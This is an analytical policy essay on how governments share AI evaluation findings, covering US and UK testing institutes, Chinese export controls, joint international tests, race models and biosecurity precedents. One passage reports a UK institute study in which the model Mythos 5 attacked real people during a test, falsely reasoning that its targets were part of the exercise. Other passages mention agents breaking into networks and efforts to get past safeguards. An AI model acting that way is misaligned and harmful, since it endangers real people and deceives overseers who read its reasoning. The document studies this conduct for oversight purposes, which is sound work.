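When a government testing centre stops publishing, people have to rely more on companies' own claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose. That claim is too strong if it includes the British institute's work, but the institute also depends on companies for access.

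Britain's experience suggests that a security agency can still publish a lot. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the institute continued to research safety and publish its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's work as "AI safety and security research" and draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The institute says it publishes because policymakers, companies and the public all need to understand how fast the technology is developing.

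The institute's October report on Mythos 5 is a good example of what would be lost. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in which the model had tried to attack real people. In the simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

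Other developers can use this finding to improve their monitoring, because a model's reasoning may contain a false excuse that makes an attack look innocent. An attacker learns very little from it. The finding embarrasses an American company and may help its Chinese competitors, so a government concerned with advantage, and not only with misuse, might have preferred to keep it private.

The British institute's reports also let anyone read that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network, whatever the American centre publishes. If the halt was meant to hide how capable American models are, it works only while the British institute lacks access to them or agrees not to publish its findings either.

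### China's controls

China has taken similar steps for the same mix of reasons. In July, officials talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One motive was concern about American models such as Mythos. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks covered unreleased models.

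On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48). The public could comment until November 15, but from the day of the announcement exporters had to register before transferring any listed technology abroad. This requirement covers licensing a technology for foreign use as well as selling it.

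The commerce ministry mainly cites misuse to explain the draft. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026), quotes a ministry spokesperson who warned that non-state groups could use some of these technologies to endanger China and humanity as a whole. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Defenders abroad also need this vulnerability-finding technology, so the restriction could slow their work.

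Other parts of the draft have little to do with misuse. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict exports of any model with at least two trillion parameters (another name for weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Size is a poor measure of danger, since a smaller model trained on pathogen research could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-linked newspaper Global Times, is more direct about advantage, citing Chinese experts who want to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

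The draft leaves considerable room for research. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offers automatic licences for new open-source releases and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Foreigners could still query Chinese models online, including restricted ones. By October 22 the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to the state broadcaster. As written, the draft is less restrictive than the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from querying Fable 5. But this openness will be harder to maintain once a Chinese model is as capable as Mythos.

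### Which steps an information hazard would justify

The danger of misuse would justify some of these steps without any concern for national advantage:

| Step | Does misuse justify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the NSA's hacking tasks | Yes | The tasks may outline real attacks |
| Withholding the whole testing framework | No | The rules of a review don't explain how to attack anything |
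| Ending all American public reports | No | Scores and findings about released models help defenders more than attackers |
| Barring foreigners from Fable 5 | No | An American criminal could use the same way round the safeguards |
| Limiting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations | Yes | The model can find flaws faster than defenders may be able to repair them |
| Choosing only American organisations | No | An allied agency may be equally secure |
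| Holding new models back from British testers | Only while their controls are inadequate | The institute's August incident was a reason to check its controls |
| China's ban on exporting malicious-code technology | Yes | Its main use is to attack |
| China's limit on the largest models | No | Size doesn't measure danger |

The halt to public reports is the hardest measure to justify. The centre might reasonably delay a headline result about an unreleased model or leave out the elicitation method, but a complete halt also covers models that anyone can already use and reports that explain only how a model failed. The government could defend the halt if even the scores revealed something dangerous, but Britain has continued to publish such scores, and the White House has not publicly explained what harm they cause.

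The June order is also less clear than the table implies. If someone had found a method that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards, a short suspension for everyone would have been sensible. Anthropic's decision to switch the model off for all customers was closer to that than the government's order was. The government might reply that it had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using the model, whereas export law let it act against foreigners within days. That would explain why the order targeted foreigners, but not why the first group to regain access to Mythos 5 was entirely American.

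These distinctions matter for the fourth premise because the two kinds of secrecy need different remedies. Britain can address fears of misuse by improving its security, vetting its staff or agreeing to receive fewer details. Those steps would not persuade a government that wants to stay ahead, so Britain would have to offer something in return, such as findings that American testers lack, or lobby for access as Narayan did. An agreement won by lobbying may last only until the next powerful model, when the American government could again decide that its own agencies should go first.

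## What allied and rival states can share about AI safety

On the public record, close allies share more about AI safety than the argument's fourth premise predicts, but the premise is roughly right for rivals. Little of what governments share openly is sensitive. The institutes in the International Network have tested models together three times, mostly using models and questions that anyone could download, and pairs of close allies have occasionally gone further. The United States and China have announced talks and a channel for reporting incidents, which is much less than exchanging findings.

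### Where rivals can work together

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against their four risks of cooperating with a rival. One area is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The others are protocols, which are written procedures such as a common way to report incidents; infrastructure, which includes shared computers and testing software; and evaluations, which are tests of AI systems.

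| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Possible, especially for chips and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing practice | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Little, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
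| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small addition to existing tools | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, through elicitation methods | Likely in tests of hacking or weapons | Possible if partners get privileged access to models |

Verification and protocols are the easier areas because rivals can limit the work to things they already know. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A protocol records what its writers already do, so it shouldn't make anyone's models more capable, whereas an elicitation method can do so immediately. For instance, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many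 tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

The judgement about verification may be too optimistic. Governments most need to verify claims they have reason to doubt, such as a rival's promise not to train a model above a certain size. Checking that promise may reveal something the rival wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and that designing checks for chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips. Sabotage would also do more damage in verification than in a joint test, because a government could use a hidden flaw to break an agreement while appearing to keep it.

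One suggested remedy for sabotage is to develop the methods in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws. That would work well for software, such as a method of labelling AI-generated images, but it wouldn't stop an inspector from looking around a data centre. Rivals can therefore start research on verification fairly safely, but sharing it will become harder once it requires visits to real data centres.

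Evaluations, by contrast, may be easier to cooperate on than their ranking suggests. Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals could avoid most of the danger by testing for problems such as false or biased content. They also don't think governments should rule out cooperation in the harder areas.

### Sorting information for allies

Thurnherr considers what the British and American institutes should send to the rest of the International Network. If a piece of information would be useful to share, the institute asks whether it contains a company's proprietary information and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked.

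If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole network. Thurnherr calls such cases "No Brainers". If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute should keep it from the network for now, though it might still tell a particular ally. Everything else is a "Gray Area", which the institute decides case by case.

A definition of an AI incident is easy to share. It might specify how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to cause it, and nobody could use that to build a better model or carry out an attack. A detailed evaluation method is in the gray area. It would help other institutes run the test, but it might contain test tasks or elicitation techniques that are dangerous if they leak. Sharing a test result before a model's release requires high trust because a leak could help the company's competitors or a rival state.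 After release, the same result moves to the gray area, so an institute can sometimes solve the problem by waiting until then to share it.

The procedure treats commercial and security concerns alike, which is one of its weaknesses. Suppose a company privately tells an institute that its new model flatters users. The institute would keep this from the network because it is proprietary, although a leak would embarrass the company without endangering anyone. It would be better for the institute to ask the company for permission to share the information. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop volunteering information to an institute that shares too much, which gives them some power over what it shares.

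Thurnherr also warns that if institutes adopt one another's methods too readily, they may all make the same mistakes. They should therefore duplicate some of the work, even though avoiding duplication is one of the main reasons to share.

### What the institutes have tested together

The network's first joint test, in late 2024, avoided nearly every information hazard. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on public sets of questions. On school mathematics problems, the same model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test.

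The teams exchanged their code and the model's full outputs to find out why their scores differed. The differences came from limits on how much the model could write and from how each team's software picked out the final answer. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the American team, which had spent more time improving its prompts, scored 82.7, and the British team scored 73.3.

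The teams could explain these differences only because they shared elicitation details and raw outputs, which are the hardest parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation to share. Here the material was not sensitive, because the test covered school mathematics. If three institutes disagreed by the same amount about a model's ability to help make a pathogen, they would need the same exchange to explain the disagreement but would have much more reason to refuse it.

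In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members translated existing questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The automated grades were fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that tested only in English would have missed these errors, so even members without an AI company could contribute.

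Although that exercise mostly used public material, France contributed an internal cybersecurity test, which the British institute ran on Mistral Large. A government was therefore willing to share test material in a sensitive field with an ally, at least for use on a model whose weights were already public.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or leaking private information. One task was to invent a person and apply for a social security number in that person's name. Most tasks came from public collections, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The agents used simulated tools, so nobody was harmed if an agent agreed to commit fraud.

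To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful request or carry out a harmless one safely. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the AI models the institutes used to grade the agents' work disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. These figures are rough because there were only 156 tasks in each language and each was run once. The institutes were mainly interested in how to test agents.

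A separate part of the exercise used two public sets of hacking problems. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes, but faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed. Both lessons also apply to more dangerous tests, and an institute can publish them without describing an attack. Publication also exposes mistakes. For example, the full report says that Model E did worse when testers made its output more random, but the British summary says that Model F did.

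The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the other institutes used a version of one hacking test that the American centre had published. Published methods have an advantage over access to models, because a government's partners can keep using them without further permission.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found no later exercise published by the network. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya translated material, checked answers and helped with the analysis, but there is no record of either running a model. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain this, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. An institute that only checks answers contributes useful knowledge, but it may be unable to repeat the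 test on the next model.

Pairs of close allies have worked together on more sensitive material. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the American and British institutes before the model's release in 2024. The test fits Thurnherr's advice to share high-trust information only with particular allies, if at all, and is direct evidence against the fourth premise. But in September 2026 the White House asked for new models to be held back from British testers, which showed how easily such cooperation can stop.

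### The network's guide to testing

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, a guide for outside testers who use existing, automatically graded tests. The guide does not cover attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of whether a model makes people better at a task. These are among the best ways to find out whether a model is dangerous, so the ten members have agreed on guidance mainly for less sensitive research.

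The guide does give detailed advice on elicitation. Testers should explore a model's behaviour on a few questions, improve their prompts and settings on most of the rest, and keep 20–30% for the final score. Using the same questions throughout might lead them to prompts that work only on those questions. They should also record what they changed, say whether the model's safeguards were on, and describe any attempt to get round them.

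A foreign institute can use the guide's advice on how to look for a good prompt to judge whether a low score is meaningful. The advice is of little use to an attacker because it doesn't supply a prompt for a dangerous task. The general procedure for the detailed evaluation methods in Thurnherr's gray area is therefore safe to publish, even when the particular prompts are not.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends openness by default. It advises against publishing methods for defeating safeguards, but suggests that testers could send them securely to trustworthy bodies, such as the network's members. Canada thus treats the network as a suitable recipient for some dangerous findings, which Thurnherr was reluctant to do. The post doesn't show that members have exchanged such methods.

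The network's next guidance may be harder to write. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will pay particular attention to agents, for which some of the most important tests measure hacking ability. Members also have national interests to protect. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement.

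### International scientific assessments

Rivals already work together on reviews of published research. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China, along with the European Union and the United Nations, took part in the May 2024 interim version of what is now the International AI Safety Report. A UN advisory body recommended a separate scientific panel to survey AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year, and the General Assembly created a panel in August 2025 to analyse existing research.

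Bucknall and colleagues liken this kind of work to a literature review. It draws mainly on research that is already written up, and neither body can compel a government or company to provide unpublished results. An expert might know of such results privately, but readers couldn't check a conclusion that relied on them.

Because the reviewers rely on what others publish, rivals can join easily without revealing secrets. However, the reviewers may learn of a new danger long after the company or institute that found it. They also lost a source when the American centre stopped reporting on leading models in 2026.

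### Exchanges between the United States and China

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated much more than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has remained the largest since. Most of the Americans' papers, however, have no foreign co-author.

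The American and Chinese governments began later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks devoted to the subject, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, since each side could keep the promise on its own without showing the other how its systems worked.

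In September 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also established a regular dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government refers to AI. Both governments promise a channel for incidents, but the quoted passages don't define an incident.

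The definition will determine how useful the channel is. American officials might see no reason to tell China that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another American company, especially if the details would help a rival's hackers. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital, the officials would have a strong reason to call, because China might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

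States could explain that an attack was an accident, and help to stop it, without describing the technique or the model. Thurnherr's procedure suggests that agreeing in advance on which incidents require a call would be safe and take little effort. Bucknall and colleagues also list incident standards among the protocols that rivals could develop together.

### When disclosure makes a race more dangerous

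Even a finding that reveals no technique can be hazardous if it makes a rival hurry. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance, k, is x − s. The probability that state 1 wins is:

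1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. When m is 0 the result is a coin toss, and when m is very large the better-performing state almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

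Take a simplified case in which m is 8 and η is 0.5. A lead of 0.1 in performance then gives a 69% chance of winning, and each state thinks a safe victory for its rival is half as good as its own. Capability is either high or low, with equal probability, and the two levels are 1 apart. At first each state knows only its own capability. If each makes its best choice given what the other will do, disclosure has these effects:

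| True capabilities | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Both choose safety of 1; no risk of disaster | Both choose 0.5; 50% risk |
| One high, one low | The stronger chooses 1, the weaker 0.51; 0.8% risk | The stronger chooses 1, the weaker 0.63; 0.2% risk |
| Both low | Both choose 0.51; 49% risk | Both choose 0.5; 50% risk |

A strong state that doesn't know its rival's capability can be careful, because there is an even chance that it is far ahead. If two strong states disclose their capabilities and learn that they are equal, both cut safety sharply to avoid losing. When the states are far apart in capability, disclosure encourages caution instead, because the weaker state learns that it will almost certainly lose even if its rival is careful, so it gains little by rushing.

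In this example, disclosure raises the average risk across all the combinations from about 13% to 25%. But the race in the example is very decisive, and capability has only two levels. Emery-Xu and colleagues let capability take any value within a range, and find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. They cite the wartime race for the atomic bomb as a case where uncertainty encouraged speed. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

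Other research complicates both halves of the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes races between two participants who could move faster by taking unsafe actions. Falling behind led participants to act less safely, which suggests that learning one is behind may not encourage caution. In that experiment, however, the risk fell only on the participant who took it, whereas a disaster in the model harms both states.

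Secrecy can also be dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that could slow down to reduce a shared danger, and found that the slower pace was harder to sustain when capabilities were hidden. A firm that can't see what its competitor is doing has less reason to trust that the competitor is holding back.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also assumes that both states know each side's capabilities accurately once those capabilities are public. Real governments may exaggerate or conceal what they can do, so a rival might ignore an announcement it couldn't verify. The model has only two states, but several American companies are also racing one another and may respond more to a domestic competitor than to China.

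*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) cites the race model to warn that published test results could show developers they are falling behind and lead them to sacrifice safety. It suggests setting reporting thresholds high, so that competitors don't see detailed results. This would help only if competitors couldn't get the same information elsewhere. American and Chinese developers can already compare most released models through public tests, so they would learn little from one more score.

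An unexpected result from an unreleased model could change a rival's plans significantly. A government could warn its rival about such a model by describing how a safeguard failed, without revealing how capable the model was. The British institute found that Mythos 5 treated real targets as part of an exercise. Chinese developers can use this finding to look for the same false reasoning in their own models without learning how far ahead the American ones are.

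## How biosecurity shares dangerous research internationally

Biologists share dangerous research across borders under restrictions, but the arrangements that have lasted either control physical samples or cover data that almost any scientist can see. In 2011–12 American officials tried to send the full details of two bird flu experiments only to vetted scientists around the world, but could not build a system to do so. Their failure supports the argument's fifth premise, that restricted sharing cannot replace open sharing. But the officials had only a few months, and the scientists had already written the papers, so a system that governments prepared in advance might work better.

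| | Bird flu papers (planned) | Smallpox virus | GISAID, a database of virus sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Scientists and health officials with a need to know | One American and one Russian laboratory | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms |
| Who decides | Never settled | Members of the World Health Organization, with advice from an expert committee | The organisation that runs the database |
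| What they share | Full methods and results | Research reports and some DNA, under rules | Genetic sequences and where they came from |
| Enforcement | Never settled | Inspections and national laws | Suspension of accounts |

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human infections, 357 of them fatal, according to Gottron and Shea's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012), a briefing for the American Congress. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily between people.

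In 2011 two teams found signs that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people. The results suggested that a similar virus might arise in nature, so health officials had reason to prepare, but the full methods could also help someone make one deliberately.

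No single government controlled publication. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, but Fouchier worked in the Netherlands and sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal, while Kawaoka worked in the United States and sent his to *Nature*, a British one. US officials could advise the journals but had no authority over them.

The officials consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, whose members unanimously recommended in late 2011 that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The board divided the papers much as the STREAM standard divides a report on an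 AI test, giving the public the conclusions and a smaller group the sensitive methods.

According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals agreed to consider cutting the H5N1 papers only if the relevant scientists could still get the full details. Health laboratories could use those details to recognise dangerous changes in viruses they collected from birds and people. In December 2011 the American government said it was working on a secure way to send the details to the scientists who needed them.

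### Why the need-to-know system failed

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full and the shortened papers. They discussed who would qualify for the full versions, which organisation would decide, how that organisation would reach laboratories around the world and whether the recipients could keep the details secret. They concluded that a system for restricting access might be useful in future, but that nobody could set one up quickly enough for these papers.

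Some participants also doubted that the cuts would protect much. The teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. Many flu researchers had already seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert quoted in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

Export law created another obstacle. The American government controls exports of some technical information about dangerous pathogens, but it exempts fundamental research that scientists share freely. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that researchers lose the exemption once they agree to limit who can see their results. Both teams had reluctantly agreed to such limits, so they could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues overseas. Gottron and Shea point out that even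 telling a foreign student in an American laboratory about controlled information can count as an export.

These rules affected the board itself when it met again in March. Foreign experts could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued special licences, and they had to return their paper copies at the end. American export law made limited sharing harder than either full publication or secrecy. A scientist could publish fundamental research to the whole world without a licence, but might need permission to send it only to ten trusted colleagues abroad.

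Restricting the papers could also have reduced the supply of viruses to study. In 2011, WHO's members had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and those who receive the samples share the benefits. With the papers restricted, officials in a country with H5N1 outbreaks would have had to ask permission to read about a virus that threatened their own people first. Gottron and Shea warn that some countries might have seen limits on the results as a breach of the framework and become less willing to send samples.

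### The second vote

On March 29–30, 2012, the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections.

The majority thought nobody could use the revised papers to do harm in the near term, partly because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought someone could misuse Fouchier's paper in the near term. They also doubted that health agencies would benefit soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a fast-spreading flu virus in time.

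The lack of a sharing system also influenced the vote. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had told members it would be impossible to share the details with only some people. In CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), Imperiale calls this a major factor in the reversal, because it left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board's later report says only that officials had not yet found a mechanism and were still looking.

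The members had also received new explanations from Fouchier, new data on how the virus was evolving and a classified security briefing, so it is hard to know how they would have voted if a sharing system had existed. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

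Even after the reversal, the board wanted Fouchier's paper to leave out any further information that could help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. Leaving out a result is much easier than sharing it selectively, because nobody has to decide which foreigners may see it, but it also withholds the result from scientists who could have used it for defence.

The Dutch government took longer to agree. Its officials saw an export licence as their only legal tool, according to a timeline from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. Fouchier applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he might have faced up to six years in prison without a licence. A Dutch court upheld the licence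 requirement in 2013. Two years later an appeal court annulled that ruling because the medical centre already had its licence and so had no case to bring, which left unsettled whether the government had been entitled to require a licence.

In November 2012 the board listed four features that might justify restricting a finding about H5N1: the research makes a virus more dangerous, the harm could come soon, defences are missing or weak, and someone could misuse the finding with little extra information or skill. The board left the design of a sharing system to further talks. *Nature*'s editors had already ruled out cutting papers or limiting access to them in future, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system.

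A system for sharing restricted papers with vetted scientists would have had few papers to handle. In 2012, NIH reviewed 785 of its projects on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins and classed only ten as dual-use research of concern. Gottron and Shea think enough federal money might overcome the obstacles to such a system, since American officials already vet scientists who want to handle these pathogens. That vetting would settle which scientists to trust in the United States, but other governments would still have to accept the American list of approved scientists or agree on one of their own.

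### Smallpox in two laboratories

After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, the only authorised stocks of the virus stayed in the United States and the Soviet Union. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. An expert committee, described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, has overseen all research with the live virus since 1999. It also oversees inspections and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers.

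Scientists need the committee's permission to work with the live virus, even at the two approved sites. The committee has members from every WHO region, and both laboratories send representatives. It reports each year to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, which decides whether to keep the virus. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping it and planned to review the question by 2029.

WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections since 2009, eight in Atlanta and seven at VECTOR. WHO's members asked for inspections every two years, but the list shows none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. Inspectors then visited VECTOR twice in just over two years, although relations between Russia and the West had broken down over the war in Ukraine. In Atlanta in 2026, inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

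Russia and the United States probably accept these rules because each keeps its own stock of the virus and the inspectors work for WHO rather than a rival government. Both countries also benefit from the rule that nobody else may hold the virus. Hardly anyone is now vaccinated against smallpox, so an escape from either laboratory would threaten both populations. The arrangement is closer to coordination than collaboration, since the two laboratories can follow common rules without doing research together.

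Inspectors can check only the sites they know about, so the inspections give each country good evidence about the other's declared laboratory but little about what else the other might have. Nobody knows whether secret or forgotten stocks exist elsewhere. In 2014, American officials announced that they had found some old smallpox specimens.

### The synthesis of horsepox

Guarding samples protects people less once scientists can rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. By 2015, more than 45 smallpox genomes were public. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) concluded that even destroying both stocks would not permanently eliminate the virus, because someone could recreate it. WHO limits how much of the virus's DNA other laboratories may hold, but it cannot recall the published sequences.

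In January 2018 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta and a colleague published a paper on how they synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox and so to get round WHO's controls. Evans was a member of the WHO committee, but the team did not ask for its approval, and the committee learned of the work only after it was finished.

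In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) reply that they had told WHO about their research interests, taken legal advice and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. They also argue that talented scientists didn't need their paper as a blueprint, and that the work requires advanced training and facilities that few people have. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) agree that such experiments would remain difficult even after publication.

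That difficulty is real but may not last. WHO's advisers warned in 2015 that the technology was becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) reports that a company later synthesised another relative of smallpox, and that hardly anyone seemed to care. Noyce and Evans accept that synthetic biology compromises any attempt to secure a dangerous agent by locking up known stocks.

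Journals could not make up for the gap in WHO's controls. Several scientists and health experts urged the publisher to reject the horsepox paper, but its internal committee approved it. Inglesby points out that a dangerous paper needs only one willing journal, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. He wants a special review before such experiments begin. An early review might have made the horsepox experiment unnecessary, because the CDC had a strain of the virus and later said it would have been willing to share it.

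### Registered access and the pandemic agreement

Scientists launched GISAID, a database of virus sequences, in 2008, after Indonesia had stopped sending its H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories. Indonesian officials objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. GISAID's users register under their own names and promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and share the data only with other registered users. These terms protect the contributors' interests, but they do not keep the sequences secret from attackers, who could also register.

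The promise of credit helped persuade laboratories to share quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic they contributed more than 15 million sequences of the virus. But in 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to use databases without restrictions on reuse, because the restrictions made it hard to combine and republish data.

Other complaints concern who runs GISAID and how. In March 2023 it suspended the access of an international team that had analysed Chinese data from the market in Wuhan linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said the team had broken its terms, which the team denied. The following month *Science* published an investigation in which researchers described losing access without a clear explanation and struggling to find out who made the decisions. An organisation that both writes the terms and judges breaches of them has a lot of power over its users,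 particularly if they cannot appeal.

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement that would extend the bargain over flu viruses to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, donating at least 10% of production and selling the rest of that 20% at affordable prices.

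The Assembly left the operating rules to an annex, which it must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. In the negotiations, many developing countries wanted people who download sequences to identify themselves and accept terms, so that providers could trace who profited. Others worried that registration would slow research. The dispute was mainly about fairness, but a register of users would also be a first step towards keeping dangerous data from people who might misuse it.

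### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the data that could teach AI models to help make dangerous pathogens. Two of its authors had taken part in the earlier disputes, Imperiale as a member of the flu board and Inglesby as a critic of the horsepox paper. The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*).

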